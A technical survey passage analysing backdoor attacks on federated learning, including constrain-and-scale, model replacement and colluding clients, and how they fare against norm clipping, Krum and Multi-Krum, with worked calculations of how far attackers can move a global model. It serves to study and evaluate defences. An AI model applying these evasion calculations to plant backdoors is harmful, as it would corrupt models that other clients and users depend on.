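Zhuang and colleagues also test a "constraint loss" attack, whose loss closely resembles that of constrain-and-scale. It combines the classification loss with a penalty on the distance between the attacker's model and G, using a weight β in place of α. They describe no scaling step. They take the idea from 3DFed, an attack framework published in 2023. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) describes 3DFed's constraint as reducing the distance to the global model and increasing cosine similarity.

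In their discussion of results, Zhuang and colleagues call the penalty a constraint on the distance to benign models, but their formula measures the distance to the global model G. The two distances can differ considerably because honest clients also move away from G during training, and they move in similar directions if their data are alike. A malicious model that has barely moved may then stand out from the honest models even though it is very close to G. The distance to the honest models matters more for a defence that compares clients with one another.

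Two other attacks do use honest models as their reference. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, the "stealthy" version of the attack adds the error on clean data to the loss, along with a term that keeps the malicious update close to those of honest clients. The clean-data term isn't enough by itself, because very different weights can give similar errors. With both terms, the distribution of weight changes in the malicious update resembled that of an honest client.

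This attack scales up only the malicious part of the update, not the part learned from clean data. The two 2018 papers disagree about which approach is better. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* argues that scaling the whole update is ineffective before the global model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that boosting the backdoor examples makes the model forget the backdoor quickly, so the attacker must take part in every round.

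The main attack of Zhuang and colleagues also stays close to honest models, but without a penalty in the training loss. It finds the few layers the backdoor depends on, takes those from a backdoored model, and takes the other layers from an average of models that the attacker trained on clean data.

#### Length and direction together

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, use constrain-and-scale as a baseline for their new attack. They say it constrains length and direction, but give no loss formula, α or scaling factor. They list a plainly scaled backdoor as a separate baseline. The constrain-and-scale attack they tested is therefore of the same general kind as the original, but may not be identical to it.

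The new attack, Krum-Proxy, splits training into two stages. In the first, the attacker trains only on the classification loss until the model has begun to learn the backdoor. In the second, the attacker adds penalties to the loss for an update that has an unusual length and for one that lies far from a set of reference updates, which the attacker produces by training clean models on its own data. The attacker then pulls the update towards the best-placed reference if necessary and sets its length to that of a typical clean update, so it does not scale the update up to offset the averaging.

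Subramanian and colleagues also tried a version that used all the terms from the start, as the original loss does. Over 100 rounds under Krum, average main-task accuracy fell from 85.6% to 78.7%. After the backdoor first took hold, accuracy was below 75% in 22 rounds, compared with 3 for the two-stage version. They attribute this to competition between the terms early in training. Their combined loss has four terms and the 2018 loss has only two, so competition may affect the original less.

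| Attack | What it constrains | Relative to what | Does it scale up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaling | Nothing | No reference | Yes |
| Constrain-and-scale (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | The quantity the server tests, through a penalty on X | Depends on the test; G in the cosine experiment | Yes, after training |
| Train-and-scale (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Length of the submission | G | Only up to the server's limit |
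| Projected gradient descent without replacement (Wang and colleagues) | Distance, with a hard limit | G | No |
| Projected gradient descent with replacement (Sun and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | Distance, with a smaller hard limit that allows for scaling | G | Yes |
| Constraint loss (Zhuang and colleagues) | Distance, through a penalty | G | No scaling step described |
| Stealthy poisoning (*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*) | Error on clean data and distance, through penalties | Honest updates | Only the malicious part |
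| Constrain-and-scale baseline (Subramanian and colleagues) | Length and direction | Unspecified | Factor unspecified |
| Krum-Proxy (Subramanian and colleagues) | Length and distance, through penalties and a final projection | Clean updates that the attacker trains itself | No |

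## When the attack works under norm clipping

Norm clipping includes every update in the average but limits each update's norm. The attacker therefore doesn't need to evade a filter, but must either fit a working backdoor into an update with a small norm or build the backdoor up over many rounds.

### The clipping rule

Let M be the server's limit on length. The server replaces each update U with

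clip(U) = U × min(1, M / ‖U‖)

where ‖U‖ is the length of U. This multiplies all the weight changes in a long update by the same number, so its direction stays the same.

A server could instead reject every update longer than M. Honest clients with unusual data would then lose their whole contribution instead of part of it, and so would an attacker that guesses M wrongly. In the toy example, the attacker submits an update of length 15. If M is 3, rejection discards the update, while clipping shortens it to length 3. The two rules are equivalent only against an attacker that knows M and never exceeds it, which is what Sun and colleagues assume. They add that a server that rejects updates could also choose M at random.

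Clipping also removes the risk of scaling by too much. In the toy example, every factor from 2 upwards has the same effect on a server that clips at 3, so the attacker doesn't need to know N, η or even M.

Secure aggregation complicates both rules because a server cannot measure or shorten an update it cannot see. *RoFL* (2021) describes a system in which clients prove cryptographically that their hidden updates are within the limit. The server can reject an update whose proof fails but cannot shrink it, so in practice the system is closer to rejection than to clipping.

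### How far clipped updates can move the model

Suppose that m clients take part in a round, that z of them are malicious, and that the server takes a plain average. After clipping, each malicious update has length M at most. The z updates together have length zM at most, and averaging divides this by m. In one round, the attackers can therefore move the model no further than

zM / m

They reach this limit only if all their updates point the same way. If the honest updates cancel out, the attackers can install X in a single round when

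‖X − G‖ ≤ zM / m

In the toy example, with one attacker among ten clients and M = 3, the limit is 0.3. The server clips the scaled update from 15 to 3, so averaging moves the model 0.3 units toward X, which is 1.5 units away. The backdoor may or may not work a fifth of the way there. If the attacker instead trains an X within 0.3 of G, using either constrain-and-scale's penalty or projected gradient descent, the update has length at most 3 after tenfold scaling. The server doesn't clip it, and X becomes the new global model.

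Clipping still works in that second case because it forces the attacker to look for a backdoored model in a much smaller region around G, where one may not exist.

Attackers can move the model further by colluding. In the toy example, five of them could move it 1.5 units, enough to install the original X without constraining it, although they would then make up half the round. If they made their updates perpendicular to one another to avoid a test for similar submissions, the combined length would be √5 × M instead of 5 × M, and the model would move only 0.67 units.

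If the server weights clients by how much data they hold, the attackers' share of the round's data replaces z/m. A lower server learning rate shrinks the limit to zMη/N. In the 2018 CIFAR-10 set-up, where N/η is 100, one attacker with M = 3 could move the model by at most 0.03 per round.

### Building up over several rounds

The limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker that takes part in several rounds can move the model further. If the toy attacker takes part in every round and always aims at the same X, and the honest updates keep cancelling out, the model moves the full 1.5 units in five rounds.

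Honest training may undo some of this. Suppose it removes 0.05 units per round. An attacker that takes part in every round still gains a net 0.25 per round and needs six rounds. An attacker that takes part in every tenth round gains 0.3 and then loses all of it before its next turn. Raising M to 10 would let this attacker gain a full unit each time, so the backdoor would build up.

Honest training undoes more of the attack when honest clients hold data that contradict the backdoor, because training on those data keeps pushing the model away from X. Without such data, the model drifts back slowly or not at all, and clipping may only delay the attack, as Wang and colleagues found with their rare-input backdoors.

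Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, measured this kind of build-up with attackers that did not scale their updates. Four of their 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds, so it received about 80 malicious updates. It clipped every update and added random noise. By the end, a small pattern of bars in the corner of an image made the model output the attacker's label in 71% of tests on CIFAR-10 and 66% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The defence lowered main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, but it did not stop the attack.

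On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same defence limited the attack's success rate to 0.4%. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both contain small grey images in ten classes, and the experiments on both used the same number of attackers and a similar network, so the attackers' share of the clients evidently does not determine the outcome by itself.

### How small a backdoor can be

The table illustrates the distances involved with five word-prediction backdoors from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Each uses a version of the phrase "pasta from Astoria is delicious", and they scaled its update by 80. The last column applies the zM/m limit to a round of 100 clients, using the clipping bound M = 15 from a separate experiment of theirs.

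| End of the phrase | Length after scaling | Distance from X to G | Attackers needed to install X |
|---|---|---|---|
| tastes delicious | 26.7 | 0.33 | 3 |
| is amazing | 37.3 | 0.47 | 4 |
| looks delicious | 45.7 | 0.57 | 4 |
| is delicious | 53.3 | 0.67 | 5 |
| is palatable | 89.5 | 1.12 | 8 |

Word frequency explains the order. "Is" appears 8.6 million times in the Reddit data and "tastes" about 11,000 times, so the model's predictions of what follows "tastes" are much weaker and easier for the attacker to override. For the target word, higher frequency helps the attacker. "Amazing" appears 1.1 million times and "palatable" about 1,000 times, and it takes a smaller change to make a model suggest a word that it already suggests often.

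None of the five fits a single attacker's budget of 0.15. However, the table probably overstates the difficulty, because training slowly was the attacker's only effort to keep these models close to G. A backdoor can also start working long before the model reaches X. A single attacker could cover 45% of the distance for "tastes delicious" but only 13% for "is palatable".

#### A theoretical bound

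Wang and colleagues approach the question mathematically, by linking backdoors to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. Their Theorem 1 shows that if such alterations exist for the attacker's chosen inputs, a small change to the model's weights can have the same effect on the unaltered inputs. The change affects a single layer, from weights W to W′, and its size satisfies

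‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε × √n / ρ

Here ε bounds the size of the alterations, n is the number of backdoor inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix containing the layer's input for every example. This value is close to zero when some examples give the layer nearly identical inputs.

The proof constructs the new layer's weights, W′, by solving a set of linear equations for the changes to W. For ordinary inputs, W′ must produce the same output as W, so the later layers behave as before. For each backdoor input, W′ must produce what W would have produced for the altered version, which is an adversarial example, so the later layers output the attacker's label. The smallest weight change that satisfies the equations grows with the size of the alterations and shrinks as ρ rises.

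With made-up values of ε = 0.1 and ρ = 2, a backdoor covering 36 inputs needs a change no larger than 0.3, which would fit the toy attacker's budget. For 100 inputs, the bound rises to 0.5. Wang and colleagues state the bound for the operator norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a signal, but the same steps give the same bound for the ordinary vector length used in clipping.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

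- The network is fully connected and uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.
- No layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1, so a small alteration to the input cannot grow on its way through the network.
- The examples, ordinary and backdoor together, produce linearly independent signals at the layer that the attacker changes.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. A layer with 512 inputs can satisfy it for at most 512 examples, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so for a realistic dataset the construction would usually have to change the model's output on some ordinary inputs.

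The result also shows only that a small change exists, not that an attacker's training would find it, that the backdoor would work on inputs outside the list, or that it would survive honest training. Even so, the result makes it implausible that clipping prevents backdoors in general, since ordinary neural networks are well known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The proof also gives a lower bound on the change in weights. The bound grows as a backdoor input gets closer to some ordinary input at the chosen layer, because the new layer has to produce different outputs for two similar signals. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to build backdoors on rare inputs, which have few ordinary neighbours.

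### A bound that stopped the attack

Sun and colleagues ran the best-known test whose results favour norm clipping. They used EMNIST, a set of handwriting data from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only 7s written by certain people, called target clients. The experiments that varied the share of attackers used 30 target clients, with about 300 images in total.

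For the test of clipping, one attacker took part in every round and used projected gradient descent to keep its scaled update within M. The three bounds gave these results:

- **M = 10.** The attacker could move the model 0.33 per round, and the backdoor took hold.
- **M = 5.** The attacker could move it 0.17 per round. Clipping alone did not stop the attack.
- **M = 3.** The attacker could move it 0.1 per round. The attack failed, and main-task accuracy barely changed.

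The bound of 3 was cheap because most honest updates were shorter than 2, so clipping hardly touched them.

With a limit of 0.1 per round, an attacker could still have moved the model a distance of 1 in ten rounds if nothing had opposed it. Since this attacker took part in every round and failed, honest training must have been undoing its progress about as fast as it was made. The experiment's setup made this likely, because honest clients could hold the same 7s with the correct label. Their other 7s also worked against the backdoor, because the attacker was training the model to classify some 7s as 1s while still recognising the rest.

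Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. With M = 10, the attack got harder as the number of target clients rose from 10 to 50, since the backdoor had to cover more handwriting styles. The attack also weakened when the attacker appeared in only one round in ten.

Sun and colleagues then returned to M = 5 and added a little random noise to every weight, which further reduced the attack's success without much harm to the main task. They borrowed the idea from differential privacy, a technique that hides any one person's influence on a model, but used far less noise than a privacy guarantee would need. They offer no method for choosing M or the amount of noise.

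### Several attackers in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, had found in 2018 that the attack could succeed despite limits on update length. They first tested a server that discards unusually long updates. Several malicious clients each sent an update just within the limit, all in the same direction. On word prediction, five attackers among the 100 clients in a round looked normal and achieved 50% success on the next global model. For some phrases, X was almost identical to G, but for others, an X close enough to G to pass could not reach 100% success because averaging with the honest models destroyed the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one or two malicious clients in a round were enough for the attack to work.

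The second test used actual clipping with added noise, as in differentially private training. Each round had 1,000 clients. The server told all of them the clipping bound, and the attackers scaled their updates to exactly that length. The attack was effective when at least 50 of the 1,000 clients (5%) were malicious. The comparison at a bound of 15 excluded five of the ten trigger sentences because their backdoored models exceeded the bound.

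These numbers are plausible given the zM/m limit. Under plain averaging, fifty attackers with a bound of 15 can move the model by up to 50 × 15/1,000 = 0.75. That is enough to install the "is delicious" model, which requires a shift of 0.67, but not the "is palatable" model, which requires 1.12.

An attacker who controls 1% of all clients would have five or more in a random round of 100 about once in 300 rounds, but would practically never have 50 in a round of 1,000, even though both are 5% of the round. To have 50 regularly, the attacker would need to control close to 5% of all clients, or about 4,000 of the 83,293 Reddit users. On the undefended server, eight users were enough for 50% mean success.

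Noise weakened the attack less than clipping did. At a noise level of 0.1, the backdoor still worked 25% of the time. This may be because noise barely shifts the model back along the line between X and G. The model has about 10 million weights, and independent noise of 0.01 on each adds up to a random movement of length 32, far longer than any the attackers can achieve. But the typical movement along any one direction is only 0.01. The noise can still do considerable damage to everything the model has learned.

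Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that norm bounds low enough and noise strong enough to defeat the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy, but Sun and colleagues found a bound that defeated it with almost no loss of that accuracy.

### When a harmless bound exists

Both findings can be true, because a server can only stop the attack cheaply if there is room between two lengths. Suppose that honest updates have length L and that the nearest model with a working backdoor lies at distance d from G. To leave honest updates alone, the server needs M ≥ L. To keep z attackers from reaching the backdoor in one round, it needs zM/m < d. A bound that does both exists only if

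z/m < d/L

In the toy example, L is 2. If the nearest working backdoor is 0.3 from G, then d/L is 15%. A single attacker has a 10% share of the round, so any M from 2 up to just below 3 stops the attack without shortening honest updates. Two attackers have a 20% share, and stopping them requires M < 1.5, which shortens every honest update.

This condition applies to a single round. An attacker that participates in several rounds can succeed with a smaller share if honest training doesn't undo its progress.

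In Sun and colleagues' task, a norm bound of M = 3 was larger than nearly all honest updates but too small for the attack to succeed. In the 2018 word-prediction tests, when 5% of the participants in a round were malicious, no bound protected both the model's accuracy and its security.

Some servers set a new M every round, which makes sense because updates get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed bound becomes looser. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against using the median length in the round because it greatly reduced the accuracy of the global model. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) shrinks every update longer than the median to the length of the shortest one, on the grounds that an update clipped only to the median could still be longer than some honest updates and so have too much influence. But an attacker that estimates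 the median and submits an update just below it avoids clipping, while half of the other clients have their updates shortened.

Aramoon, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Federated Learning*, removed this gap by clipping every update to the length of the shortest. They tested this on images of traffic signs and house numbers, with a white square in the corner as the trigger, and found that the clipping was not effective against backdoors, particularly with model replacement.

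Once the clipping bound M is below the length of every update, lowering it further shrinks the honest and malicious updates in the same proportion. This only slows training, much as a lower server learning rate would, and leaves the attacker's influence relative to the honest clients unchanged. Even when all updates have the same length, the attacker has more influence than an honest client, because honest updates largely cancel out while the attacker pushes in the same direction each time it takes part.

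### Common and rare backdoors

Sun and colleagues' result also differs from the others partly because of what the attackers were trying to teach the model. Aramoon and colleagues point out that reading ordinary 7s as 1s directly contradicts the main task. Honest clients counteract it whenever they train on their own digits. In contrast, honest clients have no images with a white square in the corner, so a model can learn to respond to the square without getting any of their data wrong, and their updates do little to remove the response.

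*RoFL* similarly distinguishes prototypical targets, which resemble much of the training data, from tail targets, which are rare in it. Adding a pixel pattern to a prototypical image made it behave like a tail target. *RoFL* concludes that norm limits give useful protection, mainly because they prevent the easy and powerful single-shot attack. Repeated attacks on tail targets still worked, but they needed a much stronger attacker.

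RoFL also argues that any limit on length is unlikely to stop those attacks without harming the model. An honest client with rare data needs to be able to teach the model something that few other clients have in their data, and an attacker with a rare backdoor does the same. A bound that blocks the attacker will therefore tend to block the honest client too.

Whether a "much stronger attacker" is realistic depends on the deployment. RoFL considers it a minor concern in most practical systems. That is reasonable for a keyboard with millions of users, where an attacker would have to compromise an enormous number of phones to control 5% of them. In a group of 20 hospitals, 5% is a single member. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of that size on CIFAR-10, with one malicious client that scaled its updates to exactly the length the server allowed. The attack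 reached 90.5% success, compared with 99.6% on an undefended server, and main-task accuracy stayed at 87.9%. The paper found that a single client could beat any bound that left the model usable.

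## When Multi-Krum accepts the malicious update

Norm clipping includes every client's update in the average, but Multi-Krum leaves some out, so an attacker must get its update selected to affect the model. Selection depends on how far the update lies from the other clients' updates. Multi-Krum can accept a large malicious update if the honest updates are widely scattered, and even a small one can be rejected if they are clustered far from it.

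### The score

Suppose that m clients take part in a round and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious. For each update, the server finds the m − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up their squared distances:

score(U) = sum of ‖U − V‖² over the m − f − 2 updates V nearest to U

An update with a low score has many close neighbours. Krum applies only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages the q updates with the lowest scores. In the toy example, with ten clients and f = 3, each score is based on an update's five nearest neighbours.

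Blanchard and colleagues limited the sum to near neighbours because two colluding attackers can defeat a sum over all the updates. If one attacker in the toy example submits an update 900 units from G and another submits one 100 units away in the same direction, the average of all ten updates lies 100 units from G, where the second attacker's update is. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server would choose the second attacker's update. Under Krum, that update's five nearest neighbours are honest ones about 100 units away, so its score is about 50,000, over a thousand times that of a typical honest update.

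### Versions of Multi-Krum

"Multi-Krum" refers to more than one procedure. In their March 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues select one update with Krum, remove it from the list, score the remaining updates again, and repeat until they have selected q updates. They also mention scoring the updates once and taking the q best, which requires less computation, but leave the resilience of this method as an open question.

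The cheaper version is the one in common use. Flower scores the updates once, and so does Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, from another federated learning library. The details vary:

- Flower's default settings are f = 0 and q = 1, so an operator who changes nothing gets plain Krum. It also weights the selected updates by the number of training examples.
- Blades squares distances that are already squared, so its scores add up fourth powers.
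- Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum*, the documentation of a library of aggregation rules, gives a default of q = m − f − 2, which is 5 in the toy example.

These differences affect how much an attacker can do, so two papers reporting results for "Multi-Krum" may have tested different defences. The toy example below uses a single scoring pass, a plain average and q = m − f = 7.

### What the proofs guarantee

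Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for Krum in a setting where machines send gradient estimates. The gradient is the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and each machine estimates it from a sample of data. The guarantee requires that:

- m is greater than 2f + 2, so with ten clients f can be at most 3.
- The honest estimates are independent draws from one distribution, and their expected value is the true gradient g.
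- The honest estimates vary little compared with the length of g.

The third condition is

η × s < ‖g‖

where s is the benign spread and

η = √( 2 × ( m − f + [f(m − f − 2) + f²(m − f − 1)] / (m − 2f − 2) ) )

When all three conditions hold, the update the server selects points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. With some further assumptions about the loss and the learning rate, training then converges to a region where the loss is almost flat.

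The proof allows for the server choosing a malicious update. To be chosen, that update must have a score no higher than any honest update's score. Honest scores are limited because every honest update has at least one other honest update farther away than any of its neighbours. The chosen malicious update therefore cannot lie arbitrarily far from the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the median, which always lies between honest values when most values are honest.

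The third condition is very hard to meet. For m = 10 and f = 3, η is about 9.1, so the true gradient must be more than nine times as long as the benign spread. Even for f = 1, it must be almost five times as long. The guarantee does not apply to the toy example, because the honest updates there average to zero. Real training also tends to stop meeting the condition as the model converges, because the gradient shrinks. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can then use the noise in the honest estimates to bias the server's choice. Model replacement also works best near convergence.

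A model can converge and still contain a backdoor, since a backdoored model can have a low loss on ordinary data. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that convergence is not enough even against an attacker who only wants to damage the model. With millions of weights, an attacker can steer training towards a bad solution while staying within the distances that rules such as Multi-Krum tolerate. For example, changing each of 10 million weights by 0.001 moves the model a Euclidean distance of only about 3.2.

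#### Guarantees for Multi-Krum

The 2017 preprint extends the guarantee to repeated selection, but only when m − q is greater than 2f + 2. With ten clients and f = 3, this condition allows selecting at most one update, which is plain Krum. With f = 1, it allows selecting up to five.

*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) proved convergence for the single-pass version with q up to m − f − 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) covered q up to m − f for a slightly modified rule that counts one more neighbour. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes its result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which overlooks the two earlier proofs. It contributes a tighter measure of how far attackers can shift Multi-Krum's output, and does not require honest clients to have similar data.

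They bound the distance between the server's result and the average of the honest updates. For m = 10, f = 3 and q = 7, the bound is about 2.8s, or 5.6 units in the toy example. They also construct a case in which the distance reaches about 1.7s. Four honest updates lie at 0 on a line, three unusual honest ones at −1, and three malicious ones just short of +1. Multi-Krum keeps the malicious updates and discards the unusual honest ones because the malicious ones are slightly closer to the four at 0.

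No aggregation rule could do much better in the worst case. Bareilles and colleagues show that, with these numbers, every rule allows a shift of at least 0.87s for some arrangement of updates. In the toy example that is 1.7 units, more than the 1.5 between G and the original backdoored model X. These results bound the damage attackers can do to the average, but the bound is a multiple of the benign spread, and a backdoor may not need a larger shift than that.

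### How far a lone attacker can go

An idealised model shows roughly where the limit lies. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that every honest update lies at distance s from their common centre, and that these offsets are all perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two honest updates is

s² + s² = 2s²

Now place one malicious update at distance d from the centre, in a direction perpendicular to all the honest offsets. Its squared distance from each honest update is

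d² + s²

When d is less than s, the malicious update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another. With five neighbours, the malicious update's score is 5(d² + s²). An honest update's neighbours are four honest updates and the malicious one, so its score is 8s² + d² + s². The malicious update's score is lower exactly when d < s. The same threshold holds for any number of neighbours greater than one.

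This happens because a widely scattered group may have no honest updates near its centre. Each honest update differs from the centre in its own way, so an attacker that submits a smaller change than the typical honest client looks more typical than any of them.

In the toy example, s is 2 and the honest updates cancel out, so their centre is G. The table shows how three submissions would fare.

| Submission | Distance from centre | Its score | Typical honest score | Result under Multi-Krum |
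|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original X, scaled by 10 | 15 | 1,145 | 40 | Rejected |
| Original X, unscaled | 1.5 | 31.3 | 38.3 | Accepted, and the model moves 0.21 towards X |
| An X only 0.28 from G, scaled by 7 | 1.96 | 39.2 | 39.8 | Accepted, and the model moves the full 0.28 to X |

The attacker scales by 7 instead of 10 because the server averages only seven updates. For full replacement, the scaled update must stay within the benign spread, so

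‖X − G‖ ≤ s / q

which is about 0.29 here. This is almost the same allowance as norm clipping with M = 3, which lets one attacker move the model 0.3. Constrain-and-scale's penalty, which keeps X close to G during training, therefore has the same purpose under both defences.

As with plain averaging, replacement is not quite exact. If the six honest updates in the average are perpendicular, they move the model a further 0.7 sideways. That is more than twice the distance from G to X and could carry the model out of a small backdoored region.

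Plain Krum gives the attacker much more freedom because it does not average updates. The original X, at 1.5 units, would have the lowest score without any scaling or effort to stay close to G, so the server would adopt it as the next global model.

#### When honest updates vary in length

Real honest updates lie at different distances from their centre. If their offsets are still perpendicular, the scores rank the updates by distance from the centre, nearest first. Suppose the nine honest distances in the toy example are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and so on up to 2.8. For Krum to select it, the malicious update must be closer to the centre than all nine, so its distance limit falls to 1.2. Under Multi-Krum with q = 7, it only has to be among the seven closest, so the limit rises to 2.4.

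Multi-Krum therefore accepts a malicious update more easily than Krum does, but the accepted update moves the model less. The attacker could move the model 1.2 units under Krum but only 2.4/7, or 0.34, units under Multi-Krum, so a high acceptance rate under Multi-Krum doesn't by itself mean the attack succeeded.

### Why collusion helps

Attackers who control several clients can submit the same update from each. The copies are at distance zero from one another, which lowers their scores. Fenaux and colleagues use this in their attack on Krum, where each additional malicious client removes one term from the sum that makes up the score.

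In the toy example with three attackers, each copy has two neighbours at distance zero and three honest ones, so its score is 3(d² + s²). If the copies lie outside the benign spread, an honest update's five nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is 10s². The server prefers the copies when

3(d² + s²) < 10s²

which gives d < 1.53s, or about 3.06 units. The attackers gain twice, because each copy can lie farther out and more copies enter the average.

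| Identical submissions | Farthest each can lie from the centre | Farthest they can move the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1.31 |

Under Multi-Krum, three attackers could move the model 87% of the way to the original X in one round. Norm clipping at M = 3 would limit them to 0.9 units, so in this example it restricts a colluding group more than Multi-Krum does.

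The extra distance matters only when attackers make up a substantial share of the clients in a round. With ten attackers among 1,000 clients and f = 10, each copy can lie only about 1% farther out than a lone attacker's update, by the same calculation.

It also depends on the server choosing f well. In the toy example, a fourth copy, one more than the server allows for, would raise the limit to 4 units and let the group move the model 2.3 units, well past X. This is hard to avoid when the server selects clients at random. If a fifth of a large pool of clients were malicious, and each round used ten clients, about one round in eight would include at least four malicious ones.

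The limit also depends on the power to which the score raises distances. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* describes Krum as adding up plain distances instead of squared ones, which would let three copies lie at 2.13s. Blades uses fourth powers, which lower the limit to 1.26s. A higher power gives more weight to the distances between the copies and the honest updates, so the zero distances between the copies help the attacker less. A lone attacker has the same limit, s, under all three versions.

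An update can do harm even when it is close to the honest average. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, Krum will select an update that points the opposite way from that average. The attackers all submit the same update, made by reversing and shrinking the honest average, and the server then moves the model in the wrong direction. This attack aims to stop training and assumes that the attackers see all the honest updates, but like constrain-and-scale, it works because Krum can accept harmful updates near the honest average.

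A server could look for identical submissions, and attackers could respond by making theirs perpendicular to one another. In the idealised model, they would then lose the scoring advantage of submitting identical updates. Each update could lie no more than 2 units from the centre, and three together would move the model only 0.49 units.

### The 2018 Krum experiment

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum against word-prediction backdoors in a single round with 1,000 participants. The attacker trained a backdoored model close to the global model and submitted it from every participant it controlled, without scaling the update.

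The honest updates were very noisy and scattered around the global model, while the attacker's copies fell in the densest region. Krum was very likely to select the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that the attack was easier against Krum than against plain averaging. Under averaging, one attacker among 1,000 participants has to overcome a thousandfold dilution, but under Krum the attacker's model only has to be selected.

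They then argued that Multi-Krum was "similarly vulnerable", because an attacker could scale its update as before and use the training penalty to keep it close to the global model. They didn't report testing this, and the Krum experiment doesn't establish it. For a lone attacker to fully replace the global model with X, X must lie within s of G under Krum, but within s/q under Multi-Krum. If the server averaged 700 of 1,000 updates and s were 2, X would have to lie within 0.003 of G. Several attackers could split the scaling by submitting identical updates. With f = 300, however, about 365 attackers would have to do this, supplying just over half of the selected updates, before X could lie as far from G as Krum allows for a single attacker.

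The five word-prediction backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured lay between 0.33 and 1.12 from G before scaling. Krum would choose any of them over honest updates that lay farther from G. Under Multi-Krum with 100 clients and q = 70, a lone attacker would have to scale them to lengths between 23 and 78, so even the smallest would pass only if the benign spread were at least 23. Training with a distance penalty might produce smaller backdoor updates, and moving G only part of the way to the backdoored model might be enough, but the experiment did not measure either under Multi-Krum.

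### The case for a bypass, premise by premise

The argument that constrain-and-scale can get past Multi-Krum has four premises. Each is plausible in some deployments and doubtful in others.

#### Honest updates are scattered

The attacker needs honest updates to be spread apart. In the 2018 experiments, they were almost perpendicular to one another, as the idealised model assumes. Honest updates vary because clients' data differ and, according to Aramoon and colleagues, because training involves randomness.

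The most serious objection is that clients with similar data send similar updates. Suppose the honest updates in the toy example still have length 2 but share a movement of 1.9 units. Their spread around the new centre is then only 0.62, while a malicious model that stays very close to G lies about 1.9 from that centre. Its score is about 20, compared with about 4 for an honest update, so the server rejects it. To pass, the attacker would have to copy the shared movement and add no more than 0.62 of its own, which averaging would reduce to 0.09.

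Subramanian and colleagues, whose Krum-Proxy attack directly targets the score, acknowledge this limitation. When honest updates cluster tightly, even a small deviation can keep a malicious update from being selected. The limitation is greatest with IID data and early in training, when clients still have a lot to learn in common.

A server can also reduce the spread deliberately. Blanchard and colleagues point out that estimates based on more data vary less. With independent examples, four times as much data halves the spread, which would reduce the toy attacker's allowance from 0.29 to 0.14. Aramoon and colleagues have the server average updates within groups of clients and compare the averages, which vary less than individual updates. But more data per client removes only the random part of the variation. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, their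 updates will still differ no matter how many records each has.

#### The attacker can find the centre

The attacker must also know where the honest updates will lie. This is easy near convergence, when their centre is close to the global model. Earlier in training, the attacker can estimate it by training clean models on its own data. Krum-Proxy trains six of these in every attack round, each with a randomly chosen learning rate and number of passes.

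These estimates may be inaccurate if the attacker's data are unlike everyone else's. In the toy example, a submission 1.96 from the attacker's estimate of the centre passes only if the estimate is nearly right. An error of 0.5 in a perpendicular direction puts the submission 2.02 from the true centre, just outside the limit. The attacker could leave a margin by scaling less, but this would weaken the backdoor.

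This objection works against the one about clustering, because more diverse data leave more room for a malicious update near the centre of the benign updates but make that centre harder to estimate. The attacker does best when the data are diverse and the model has nearly converged, which are also the conditions in which a long-running phone keyboard operates.

Some studies avoid the difficulty by letting the attacker see the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues do this and then move the malicious update in a straight line towards the honest average until Krum selects it. One attacker among 20 clients was enough to defeat Krum. They wanted to test defences against the strongest possible attacker, so the result shows that Krum can accept a malicious update, but not that an attacker with only its own data would find one that works.

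#### A working backdoor fits inside the spread

Fenaux and colleagues argue that any filter that accepts updates must also accept a malicious one if its deviation is small enough. A server must accept some updates to learn anything, so the attacker can always get something through. But a deviation small enough to pass the filter may be too small to create a backdoor.

As with norm clipping, the allowance s/q has to be compared with the distance to a working backdoor. The allowance can be small. In Sun and colleagues' handwriting task, most honest updates were shorter than 2. If the server applied Multi-Krum with q = 20 to its 30 clients, a spread of 2 would let a lone attacker move the model at most 0.1 per round. Under norm clipping, an attacker with the same allowance failed even though it took part in every round.

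Other backdoors, such as those with rare inputs or unusual trigger phrases, need smaller changes. One successful backdoor therefore does not establish this premise for other tasks or triggers.

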